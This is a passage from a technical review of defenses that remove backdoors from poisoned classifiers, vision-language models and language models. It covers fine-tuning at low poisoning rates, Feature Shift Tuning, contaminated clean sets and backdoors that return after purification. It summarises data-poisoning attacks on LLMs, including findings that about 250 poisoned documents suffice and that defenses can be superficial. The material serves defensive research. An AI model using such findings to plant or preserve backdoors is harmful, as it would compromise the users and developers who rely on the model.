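PURE, fine-pruning and the other head-pruning rules all end by fine-tuning on clean data, which has to remove whatever remains of the backdoor after pruning. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested fine-tuning alone on image classifiers poisoned at five different rates. It removed backdoors planted with 10% or 20% poisoned images but mostly failed against those planted with 5% or less. The head-pruning tests assumed attackers who poison 20% to 50% of their data, so it matters whether fine-tuning also fails at low poisoning rates in text models, but the evidence on this is limited and conflicting.

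### From 20% poisoning to 0.5%

Min and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. BadNets puts a small patch in the corner of the image, and Blended mixes a faint second image into the whole picture. SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. The poisoning rates ran from 20% (about 10,000 images) down to 0.5% (about 250). The highest rate for the label-consistent attack was 10%, because one class is only a tenth of the data.

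The defender had 1,000 trigger-free images, 2% of the training set, and could either fine-tune the whole network or retrain only its last layer. At 10% poisoning and above, retraining the last layer reduced attack success to below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Both methods failed against three of the attacks at 5% poisoning and below, and against the label-consistent attack below 5% poisoning.

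The researchers then tried two variants that reset the last layer to random values. The table averages results for the four attacks over poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| What the user trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defense) | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Only the last layer | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| All layers | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| All layers, after resetting the last one | 93.64% | 52.60% |
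| All layers except the last, which is reset and frozen | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Clean accuracy is a misleading guide here, since the method that kept the most accuracy did not weaken the backdoor. Results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning all layers left BadNets working on over 99% of triggered images, but SSBA on only 30.2% at 1% poisoning and 12.7% at 0.5%. At the lower rate, SSBA had worked on only half of triggered images before fine-tuning. Even the best method in the table left the label-consistent attack working on 65.0% of triggered images at 1% poisoning.

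These failures occurred with fairly gentle fine-tuning. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03 because they wanted to keep clean accuracy at around 92%. Xu and colleagues needed a rate of 0.05 to remove the backdoors from all fourteen of their models. A higher learning rate might therefore remove some of the backdoors that survived, but reduce accuracy.

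The difference Xu's group found between the BackdoorBench models and its own also seems to fit, since the BackdoorBench models had a poisoning rate of 10% and the group's own had 5%. But the two sets of models also had different training recipes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the poisoning rate. The 2023 experiment isolates it better because it used one recipe for all four attacks at every rate.

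Abad and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with 100 classes. One of their defenses, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to teach the original. Averaged over several attacks and networks, it left an ASR of 32% to 33% at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, and 20% to 25% at 5% and 20%. Many other defenses left a higher ASR when more of the data was poisoned. With one that filters suspicious training images, the ASR rose from 41% at the lowest poisoning rate to 95% at the highest.

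### Overlapping features

Most layers of a classifier like ResNet-18 turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class. Min and colleagues think that the features of triggered images form their own group when many training examples are poisoned, but lie among those of the target class's clean images when few are.

If triggered images have nearly the same features as clean target images at low poisoning rates, that would explain why retraining the last layer doesn't work there. The last layer receives only the features, so any weights that classify the clean target images correctly will also send the triggered ones to the target class. The earlier layers have to change, but ordinary fine-tuning barely moves them because the model already fits clean images well. When the triggered images form a separate group at high rates,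 the last layer can change its output for that group without losing accuracy elsewhere. Nothing in the clean data requires that change, though, so this account explains why retraining can succeed at high rates, but is weaker at explaining why it does.

The evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which project the features into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In the plots for the Blended attack, the triggered images are separate from the target class at 10% poisoning but mixed with it at 1%. They stay mixed after the user fine-tunes all layers, whether or not the last layer is reset first. They separate when the user resets the last layer, freezes it and trains the rest, which is also the variant with the lowest ASR.

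That match is suggestive, but groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separable by a straight boundary in the full feature space. The comparison of poisoning rates covers only one attack at two rates, and the researchers judged the separation by eye. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier to tell triggered images from clean target images at each poisoning rate and see whether its accuracy drops.

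The defenses are better evidence for the account than the plots. More than half the attacks still worked after resetting the last layer and then training all the layers, so the reset alone doesn't explain the improvement. Forcing the earlier layers to adapt seems to matter, although the experiment can't show that separating the features removed the backdoor.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Freezing a random last layer forces the features to move, but it cost almost three points of accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues propose, lets the last layer learn while pushing it away from its old weights. The user resets the last layer and then fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

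L_C + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

L_C is the classification loss on clean data, w is the current last layer and w₀ is the last layer of the downloaded model, both written as vectors. ⟨w, w₀⟩ is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and α sets how much it counts. After every training step, the user rescales w to have the same norm as w₀.

Because w and w₀ have the same length, the penalty depends only on the angle between them. Suppose w₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5. The inner product is 25 if w is also (3, 4), 0 if w is (4, −3), which is at a right angle to w₀, and −25 if w is (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. Without the length constraint, training could keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, for example reaching an inner product of −250 at (−30, −40), without improving classification.

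The method aims to shift the features of triggered images, but the user has no such images, so it uses the old last-layer weights as a proxy. These weights record how the backdoored model mapped features to classes. If the new last layer has to map them differently, the earlier layers must change to keep clean images correctly classified, and the trigger should no longer lead to the target class.

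FST also kept overall ASR on CIFAR-10 below 2% with only 50 clean images, or 0.1% of the training set. Min and colleagues credit the length constraint, which narrows the range of weights that training has to search. The push away from w₀ probably also helps, because it comes from the downloaded model itself and is equally strong however few images the user has. The table shows averages at poisoning rates of 5% and below, with larger clean sets of 2% of the training data for the first two datasets and 5% for the others.

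| Dataset and model | ASR before | ASR after FST | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), ResNet-18 | 82.1% | 0.4% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained Swin Transformer | 87.4% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, pretrained Swin Transformer | 95.4% | 0.2% | 85.2% | 79.7% |

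### Where Feature Shift Tuning falls short

The last two rows are closest to the situation of someone who downloads a large pretrained model, and in those rows FST lowered accuracy by more than five points. It also had little advantage over resetting the last layer and fine-tuning the whole model, which left an ASR of 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 1.9% on Tiny-ImageNet with slightly better accuracy.

How well FST works also depends on the network's design. The original version failed to remove the backdoor on VGG19, whose classifier has several layers instead of one. Extending the penalty to all those layers reduced the average ASR to 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points across attacks.

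The user also has to choose α. Min and colleagues found that results on CIFAR-10 hardly changed over a wide range of α, but they used 0.2 there and 0.001 for the Swin models. A user with an unfamiliar model would have to find a value by watching clean accuracy.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, re-ran FST against six known attacks on four image datasets, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The ASR afterwards was below 10% in 71 of the 72 tests, though a few of the backdoors had barely worked before FST. In the remaining test, WaveAttack on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the ASR was 13.8% and clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. Wang and colleagues also built a new attack to withstand such defenses, and its ASR after FST was between 31.5% and 100%. Even a very low ASR may not last, since *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that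 purified models can quickly regain the backdoor.

### Light poisoning in language models

Text researchers have mostly tested heavy poisoning. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) mainly uses a poisoning rate of 20%, in line with earlier work on BERT. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) poisons half the training data in its main tests, also following earlier work. At a rate of 0.1%, its model didn't learn the backdoor at all.

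The most direct evidence from text models goes against the image result. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) compares its own attack with a word trigger planted in BERT by poisoning 0.1% to 1% of the training data. Fine-tuning on a related clean dataset, such as SST-2 for a model poisoned on IMDB, sharply reduced the word trigger's success at all three poisoning rates. In the PURE tests, a BadNets backdoor planted with 50% poisoning still worked on 83% of texts after the same move from IMDB to SST-2.

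Those two results suggest that lighter poisoning makes a rare-word backdoor easier to remove, but the comparison is weak. Kurita and colleagues measured far less than 83% for BadNets on the same two datasets, so the gap may come from differences between the labs rather than the poisoning rate.

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that clean fine-tuning on a small related dataset greatly weakened the trigger in FLAN-T5, a small model. However, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on instruction data that need very little poisoning and still succeed at high rates after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

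The poisoning rate may be the wrong thing to measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned images fell along with the rate, and either could have caused the reversal.

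To test whether backdoors can be removed, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples and then on harmless ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, three backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds under further clean pretraining, depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the training batches. Souly and colleagues thought three cases were too few to explain why.

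Very light poisoning of pretraining data had a different result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor worked on 20% to 24% of prompts after each of three stages of later clean training, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At rates of 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. Each figure comes from a single run. The backdoor rarely worked before the later training, even at 0.1%, so it's unclear whether that training removed the backdoors planted at lower rates or the model never learned them.

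### What the image results imply for head pruning

The published head-pruning results come from the range of poisoning rates where clean fine-tuning works best on image classifiers. If text models behaved the same way, those results would be too optimistic, and PURE's final step would do less against a supplier who had poisoned only 1% of the training data.

It looks doubtful that the image result extends to text when the trigger is a rare word. In the PURE tests, plain fine-tuning left a strong backdoor in heavily poisoned BadNets models, although success would be expected from the image result. This is probably because clean text never updates the trigger word's embedding. An image patch has no embedding of its own, because the network processes it with the same filters as the rest of the image.

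Structure and style triggers, which use ordinary words, are a closer parallel. Plain fine-tuning seems to have removed most of both backdoors at poisoning rates of 30% and 20%. It might remove less at 1%, but Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the structure backdoor would also be weaker from the start. Settling this would require running PURE against the same attack at several poisoning rates and measuring the LFR both before the user's first fine-tuning and at the end.

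## Clean sets that are contaminated or drawn from other data

Most of the experiments so far gave the defender trigger-free examples from the same dataset as the test examples. A user who gathers reviews from the web can't count on either condition. Some reviews may contain the trigger, because an attacker can post reviews too. Even if all the reviews are clean, they may differ from the texts the supplier trained on or the texts the model will classify in use.

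### A few poisoned examples in the clean set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put poisoned examples into the clean sets of five defenses. Of these, only Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from a finished model. The others look for poisoned training data or backdoored networks, or train a new model on mislabelled data.

| Defense | Measure | Poisoned examples in the clean set | Before | After |
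|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | share of poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD (detects backdoored networks) | AUC, where guessing scores 50% | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | ASR | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net (trains on mislabelled data) | accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues tested the two removal methods on a traffic-sign classifier whose backdoor succeeded 97.4% of the time without a defense. They compared only the attack success rate for these methods, so the test doesn't show whether a drop in clean accuracy would have warned the user.

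Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that sends clean images to one class and treats it as the likely trigger. It pastes the patch onto some of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, which weakens the link between trigger and target class. I-BAU works similarly but, according to Zeng and colleagues, patches fewer images. Any poisoned images in the clean set strengthen the link again, and they have more influence when there are fewer patched images. In a hypothetical case with eight poisoned images, 200 patched images would outnumber them 25 to 1, but 20 would outnumber them only 2.5 to 1. This is a plausible reason for I-BAU's greater sensitivity, but the comparison doesn't test it because the number of patched images isn't varied.

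None of the five defenses prunes anything, but PURE does, and the pilot's scores for head 6 (below 0.0005 on ordinary reviews and above 0.0035 on triggered ones) allow a rough estimate of how contamination would affect it. If 1% of the validation texts contained the trigger, the head's average score would be about 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.0035 = 0.00053. That is hardly higher than its score on ordinary reviews alone, so PURE would probably still prune the head early.

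The fine-tuning afterwards is more vulnerable. If a share ε of the user's training texts are triggered and have the attacker's label, the user's loss is (1 − ε)L_C + εL_P, where L_C is the loss on the clean texts and L_P the attacker's loss. One step then changes the attacker's loss by about

−η[(1 − ε) ∇L_P · ∇L_C + ε‖∇L_P‖²].

The second term inside the brackets is never negative, so it always strengthens the backdoor. It is close to zero while the backdoor works well, because L_P is then near its minimum. Once pruning has damaged the backdoor, the gradient grows and the poisoned texts start to repair it. PURE's penalty also applies to these texts and would counteract the repair by discouraging attention to the trigger. An experiment would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

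Overlap with the attacker's data can also help the defender. Xu and colleagues found that their code had given the defender exactly the images whose labels the attacker had changed, but with the correct labels. Fine-tuning on these images directly contradicts the attacker's training. When the researchers drew the attacker's and defender's sets separately, the estimated change in accuracy from removing the backdoor itself fell from 1.05 points to 0.02. Other experiments that draw both sets from one pool could contain the same mistake.

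### Sifting out a clean subset

Inspecting a clean set by hand can leave many poisoned images in it. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 workers from three data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The workers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both image and label. When it changed only the image, they missed over 86%, about as many as they would have missed by guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

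Even the better result is not good enough for I-BAU. Of 100 poisoned and 900 clean images, about 11 poisoned and roughly 818 clean ones would pass inspection. The resulting set would still be 1.3% poisoned, and 0.8% was enough to bring the backdoor back. A person would probably spot "cf" in a film review more easily than a faint pattern in a small photo, but might miss a review rewritten in an unusual sentence structure.

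Five automatic outlier-detection methods did no better. Against a BadNets attack, 62% to 76% of the images they chose for the target class were clean, compared with 67% of randomly chosen images.

META-SIFT, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean examples makes large errors on poisoned ones. It looks for the split of a mixed dataset D into a training part B and a remainder that makes these errors largest:

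B* = argmax_B Σ_{z in D∖B} L(θ*(B), z), where θ*(B) = argmin_θ Σ_{z in B} L(θ, z).

θ*(B) is the model trained on B, and L is its loss on an example z. B has to contain equal numbers from each class and at least half of the data, on the assumption that most examples are clean.

Trying every split is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small network sets the weight from the example's current loss, and training alternates between updating the classifier on the weighted examples and updating the weights. Two passes over the data are enough. The user repeats this five times, weights randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class.

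On CIFAR-10, none of the 1,000 images that META-SIFT selected was poisoned under any of twelve attacks. The two removal methods worked as well with the sifted images as with truly clean ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on traffic signs for the BadNets backdoor.

| 1,000 images given to the defender | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| Random sample of the poisoned training set | 62.7% | 96.6% |
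| Selected by META-SIFT | 16.4% | 10.7% |

Zeng and colleagues also disguised the poisoned images with noise designed to raise their weights, and the method still selected only clean ones. But the method can reliably extract only about 5% of a dataset, which is 2,500 images from CIFAR-10 but only 15 reviews from a set of 300. It therefore suits someone with a large untrusted dataset better than a downstream user with a few private reviews.

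*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a trusted public model that matches images with text, to separate poisoned images from clean ones. CLIP's predictions are uncertain for images whose labels the attacker has changed, so these images are easy to set aside. Existing defenses sometimes worked better with the remaining images than with a truly clean 5% of the data.

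### Clean images from another source

Sifting out poisoned examples doesn't help when every example is clean but drawn from a different distribution than the model's training data. Removal methods still commonly assume that the two distributions match. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, gives the defender a small sample from the training distribution.

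Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, including on a pruning method. They trained image classifiers on 95% of CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images poisoned. The defender's 2,500 clean images came from the unused 5% of CIFAR-10, brightness-shifted copies, an image generator, or shrunken ImageNet photos. They always measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR for the BadNets attack.

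| Clean set | Adversarial neuron pruning | Fine-tuning | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused CIFAR-10 images | 89.0%, ASR 1.3% | 88.7%, ASR 1.9% | 86.5%, ASR 0.2% |
| Brightness-shifted | 86.9%, ASR 0.3% | 88.2%, ASR 1.6% | 86.3%, ASR 0.5% |
| Synthetic | 88.4%, ASR 0.5% | 86.2%, ASR 3.2% | 85.0%, ASR 0.3% |
| ImageNet photos | 82.7%, ASR 0.0% | 76.4%, ASR 1.7% | 77.6%, ASR 0.3% |

All three defenses removed the backdoor with every clean set, but mismatched clean sets lowered accuracy. Using ImageNet photos instead of unused CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by 6.3 points for pruning and 12.3 points for fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues conclude that methods which change fewer parameters lose less accuracy. The difference is not always large, though, since one of their fine-tuning methods lost only 6.9 points. PURE and fine-pruning fine-tune after they prune, so the accuracy losses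 from both steps could add up.

The low ASRs may depend on the attack. At 10% poisoning, BadNets is fairly easy to remove by fine-tuning, so a mismatched clean set could do little harm in this test. With the Blended attack, fine-tuning had difficulty removing the backdoor when it used clean images the model had already seen in training. Unseen images worked better, probably because they moved the parameters further from their starting point.

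Wei and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the images before using them. For each image x with label y, they look for a small change δ that minimises L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the backdoored model and no pixel may change by more than 0.1. This makes the image resemble the model's training data more closely. With the ImageNet photos, it raised accuracy from 82.7% to 86.5% for pruning and from 76.4% to 85.1% for fine-tuning, and the ASR stayed below 2%. Using a backdoored model to alter the clean data is slightly worrying, but Wei and colleagues found no sign that the altered images resembled poisoned ones. Text has no pixels, so a version for reviews would have to alter the word embeddings.

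### A useful head that looks idle

Mismatched data can mislead head pruning in a way the user wouldn't notice. In an invented example, the user's 300 private reviews come from a site that stores star ratings separately, so none of the texts mentions a rating. Once in use, the classifier will also receive forum posts, and a fifth of all its inputs will contain a rating such as "2/10". One head gives most of its CLS attention to the rating when there is one, and otherwise spreads its attention evenly.

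On the 300 reviews this head has low variance, so PURE prunes it early. The gradient rule of Chapagain and colleagues would probably prune it too, because its keys hardly affect the loss on texts without ratings. Suppose that accuracy with and without the head is as follows:

| Texts | Share of inputs in use | With the head | Without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Rating | 20% | 90% | 60% |
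| All inputs in use | 100% | 91.6% | 85.6% |

The validation reviews contain no ratings, so validation accuracy stays at 92% and the 85% limit doesn't stop the pruning. But the model loses six points of accuracy in use. The second fine-tuning can't restore the skill, since the training reviews have no ratings to learn from.

This head behaves as a hijacked head would under PURE's assumptions, and the user can't tell from the clean set alone whether it reacts to "2/10" or "bb". Adding every kind of text the model will process to the clean set would protect the useful head, but drawing on more sources raises the chance that one of them contains poisoned examples.

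When adversarial neuron pruning used ImageNet photos to choose which neurons to prune, the model did worse on CIFAR-10 images. A user who had only the ImageNet photos could not have measured that loss.

### Mismatched data in vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses clean data in a way that tolerates mismatch better. Its method, OrthoPurify, cleans models that generate text about images. The attacker has fine-tuned only the adapter, which passes image features to the language model. Unlike the review classifier's user, the defender has the adapter's original public weights as a trusted reference.

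The method works on each weight matrix of the adapter:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get the suspect update, ΔW.
2. Fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and compute its update in the same way.
3. Find the ten directions in which each update changes the matrix most, and measure the angles between the two sets.
4. Treat a direction of the suspect update as hijacked if its angle to the clean update is over 50 degrees.
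5. Remove those directions by computing W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the hijacked directions.

In the tests, most directions of the two updates were within 30 degrees of each other, but each backdoored model had at least one direction that was more than 70 degrees away.

The mismatch test used the same backdoored models throughout and changed only the 64 clean examples. The attacker had trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe pictures from COCO, a large set of captioned photos. The BadNet attack replaced the caption with a fixed phrase, and TrojVLM inserted the phrase into a normal caption. CIDEr measures how closely captions match ones written by people, and higher scores are better.

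| Source of the clean examples | BadNet: ASR | BadNet: CIDEr (121.5 before) | TrojVLM: ASR | TrojVLM: CIDEr (107.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (same data) | 0% | 125.9 | 0% | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k (other photos) | 0% | 111.8 | 0% | 122.4 |
| COCO with captions cut to about four words | 0% | 112.0 | 0% | 121.2 |
| VQAv2 (questions with short answers) | 0% | 119.3 | 0% | 108.6 |

The backdoor disappeared in all eight tests, and mismatch again affected only the quality of ordinary answers, lowering CIDEr by 7 to 21 points compared with matching data. The drop didn't grow steadily with the mismatch. The question-answering data gave the best result of the three mismatched sources for BadNet and the worst for TrojVLM.

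OrthoPurify tolerates mismatched data because it never trains the suspect model on the clean examples, using them only to estimate which directions a normal update would take. Data from another task makes this estimate worse, so the method may remove some directions that the model needs for captions. It still removes the backdoor's direction as long as no clean data moves the weights that way. Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument for using so few steps assumes that the gradients come from the same distribution, so the evidence for this tolerance comes from the eight tests. They did not repeat those tests with the pruning methods they used as baselines.

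### Unlabelled data

A user may also have plenty of suitable texts but no labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the suspect model's outputs in place of labels. The method copies the model, resets some of the copy's weights to random values (about 1% in the first layers and up to 27% in later ones), and trains the copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities on unlabelled images. When the images contain no trigger, these outputs mostly reflect the original's normal behaviour.

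The table gives averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Before any defense, ASR was 97.2% and clean accuracy was 92.7%. The pruning methods in the last two rows used labelled images.

| Method and images | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Copying, 2,500 traffic signs | 82.6% | 18.0% | 83.9% |
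| Copying, 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet | 91.1% | 15.3% | 61.8% |
| Copying, 20,000 varied ImageNet photos | 92.0% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| Fine-pruning, 2,500 labelled from CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 22.6% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 2,500 labelled from CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

Missing labels did little harm when the images came from the right dataset. With other images, some backdoors survived. In contrast, the mismatched but correctly labelled sets used by Wei and colleagues mostly reduced accuracy. When the unlabelled images were traffic signs, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image survived almost intact. Pang and colleagues suspect that the signs' simple shapes set off that backdoor by accident. The copy would then learn the attacker's answer from the original model, and the user would have no labels to correct it.

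Adding more photos from the wrong source, Tiny-ImageNet, raised the attack success rate for three of the attacks, possibly because some of the photos contain faint noise like the triggers. Using more image classes while keeping the total at 2,000 photos tended to lower the rate.

An attacker can also exploit this weakness deliberately. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor tied to patterns common in ordinary images passed to a new model that learned from the backdoored one using only clean images, even when those images came from another source.

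## Purified models that relearn the backdoor

Almost every removal result so far is an ASR measured straight after the defense. Even when the ASR is low, most of the parameters behind the backdoor may still be in place, and a little more training could then bring the backdoor back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), by the group that developed Feature Shift Tuning (FST), tested this on backdoored image classifiers that a defense had already purified. Most of the backdoors returned after five passes over a small dataset containing a few triggered images.

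### The retuning test

The researchers planted the four attacks from their 2023 study (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack) in classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They left out the label-consistent attack on the two larger datasets, where it didn't reliably plant a backdoor. They then purified the models with five methods:

- adversarial neuron pruning (ANP)
- I-BAU
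- FST
- FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards parameters that small disturbances barely affect
- BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the model and clean images, then trains the model to ignore it

Next they retuned each purified model on 1,000 images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), nearly all of them clean. On CIFAR-10, the set contained five triggered images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack, all with the attacker's label. The larger datasets needed 10 to 35 triggered images.

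Any model will learn a backdoor from enough triggered examples, so the researchers also retuned a never-poisoned model on the same images. They chose the number of images with this comparison in mind. On CIFAR-10, using ten BadNets images instead of five would have noticeably raised the never-poisoned model's ASR, and the test would no longer have distinguished relearning a backdoor from learning it for the first time.

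The table shows averages over the four attacks for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was measured before retuning.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
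| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Trained on real triggers with correct labels | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

FST had the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy of the five methods, so it would have ranked first in any ordinary comparison, but the FST model regained nearly the whole backdoor. Training it on a single triggered image five times raised the Blended attack's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%.

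The paper gives the average recovery as about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, but these are the levels the ASR reached, not the increases. In the detailed results, the ASR rises from 1.9% to 82.1% for ANP, a gain of 80 points, and from 1.3% to 84.8% for FST, a gain of 84. The ANP average covers only CIFAR-10, and both averages leave out the models poisoned at 1%. ANP did better at that rate, with an ASR after retuning of 87.1% for BadNets, 48.2% for SSBA and only 0.8% for Blended. With FST, the ASR still ended above 80% on all three.

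The size of the gap probably depends on the retuning set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model may fail to learn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples alone but learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. A never-poisoned model that doesn't learn the backdoor from one mixture might therefore learn it from another. The 2024 comparison is fair because every model got the same mixture, but it shows the gap only for that mixture.

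### Real triggers with correct labels

The most informative row in the table is a control that ordinary users could not run because it requires the real trigger. The researchers added the trigger to a tenth of the defender's clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the backdoored model for 20 passes. After retuning, the average ASR of these models was at most 3.3% in every combination of dataset, network and poisoning rate, about the same as for never-poisoned models.

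The control suggests that the five purification methods did not fail from too little training. I-BAU and FT-SAM trained for 20 passes, as the control did, and ended at 98% and 87%. Unlike them, the control also had examples of the trigger with the right answer.

A short calculation for a two-class classifier, such as the film-review model, shows why those examples matter so much. For a triggered text, let z be the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the probability it gives to the attacker's label. The loss for the correct label is log(1 + e^z), and its gradient is p∇z. One training step with learning rate η therefore changes z by about

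−ηp‖∇z‖².

This is never positive, so the step always weakens the backdoor on that text, and the effect is strongest while the backdoor works and p is close to 1. A step on a clean text can weaken or strengthen the backdoor, as in Kurita and colleagues' formula. The size of its effect is proportional to q, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which is already small because the model classifies clean texts well. With q at 0.02 and p at 0.99, the clean text's effect is about fifty times weaker, even if its gradient points in the direction that weakens the backdoor.

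Longer clean training may add little for the same reason. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a poisoned language model on clean data, ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in training removed about as much as the one before. Still, the 2024 experiment doesn't prove that clean tuning can never be enough, because it had no plain fine-tuning run that differed from the control only in the triggered images, and it didn't include the high learning rates that worked for Xu and colleagues.

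BTI-DBF also trains on triggered images with correct labels, but its triggers are approximate reconstructions. This training lowered the ASR at first, but the models then relearned the backdoor almost completely.

### Why purified models relearn so quickly

The researchers' explanation is that purification moves a model only a short way from the backdoored one. They tested this by blending the parameters of the two models:

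W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

where W₀ is the backdoored model, W₁ the purified one and t runs from 0 to 1. If a parameter is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, it is 0.6 in the halfway blend. They then measured the ASR of the blends.

For the ordinary methods, the ASR passed 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. For the correct-label control, it was still at or below 2% at that point and rose only when the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. Retuning therefore has to move an ordinary purified model only a short distance to restore the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed across the blends, so a user with only clean data cannot tell how far the model has moved.

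Yang and colleagues found a similar remnant in a backdoored vision-language model by measuring how much of the attacker's weight change along the hijacked directions remained after each defense. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP and a data-free pruning method all left at least 93%, although fine-pruning had cut the ASR of one attack to 0.6%. Their method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17%.

### Path-Aware Minimization

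Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to push the model further from the backdoored one without the real trigger. It trains on clean images and on images with BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, all correctly labelled, and minimises

L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖).

At each update, PAM takes a step from W, the model under repair, back towards the backdoored model W₀, with ρ setting the length of the step. It computes the gradient at this shifted point and applies it to W. The backdoor is stronger there, so the triggered images still produce a large gradient after the ASR of W has fallen. In ordinary fine-tuning, that gradient would have almost vanished and the model would have stopped changing.

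PAM starts from the same reconstructed triggers as BTI-DBF, but its attack success rate (ASR) after retuning was 4.6%, compared with 92.1% for BTI-DBF. Replacing PAM's step towards the backdoored model with FT-SAM's more general perturbation brought the ASR of every attack back to at least 92%, which suggests that the direction of the step matters.

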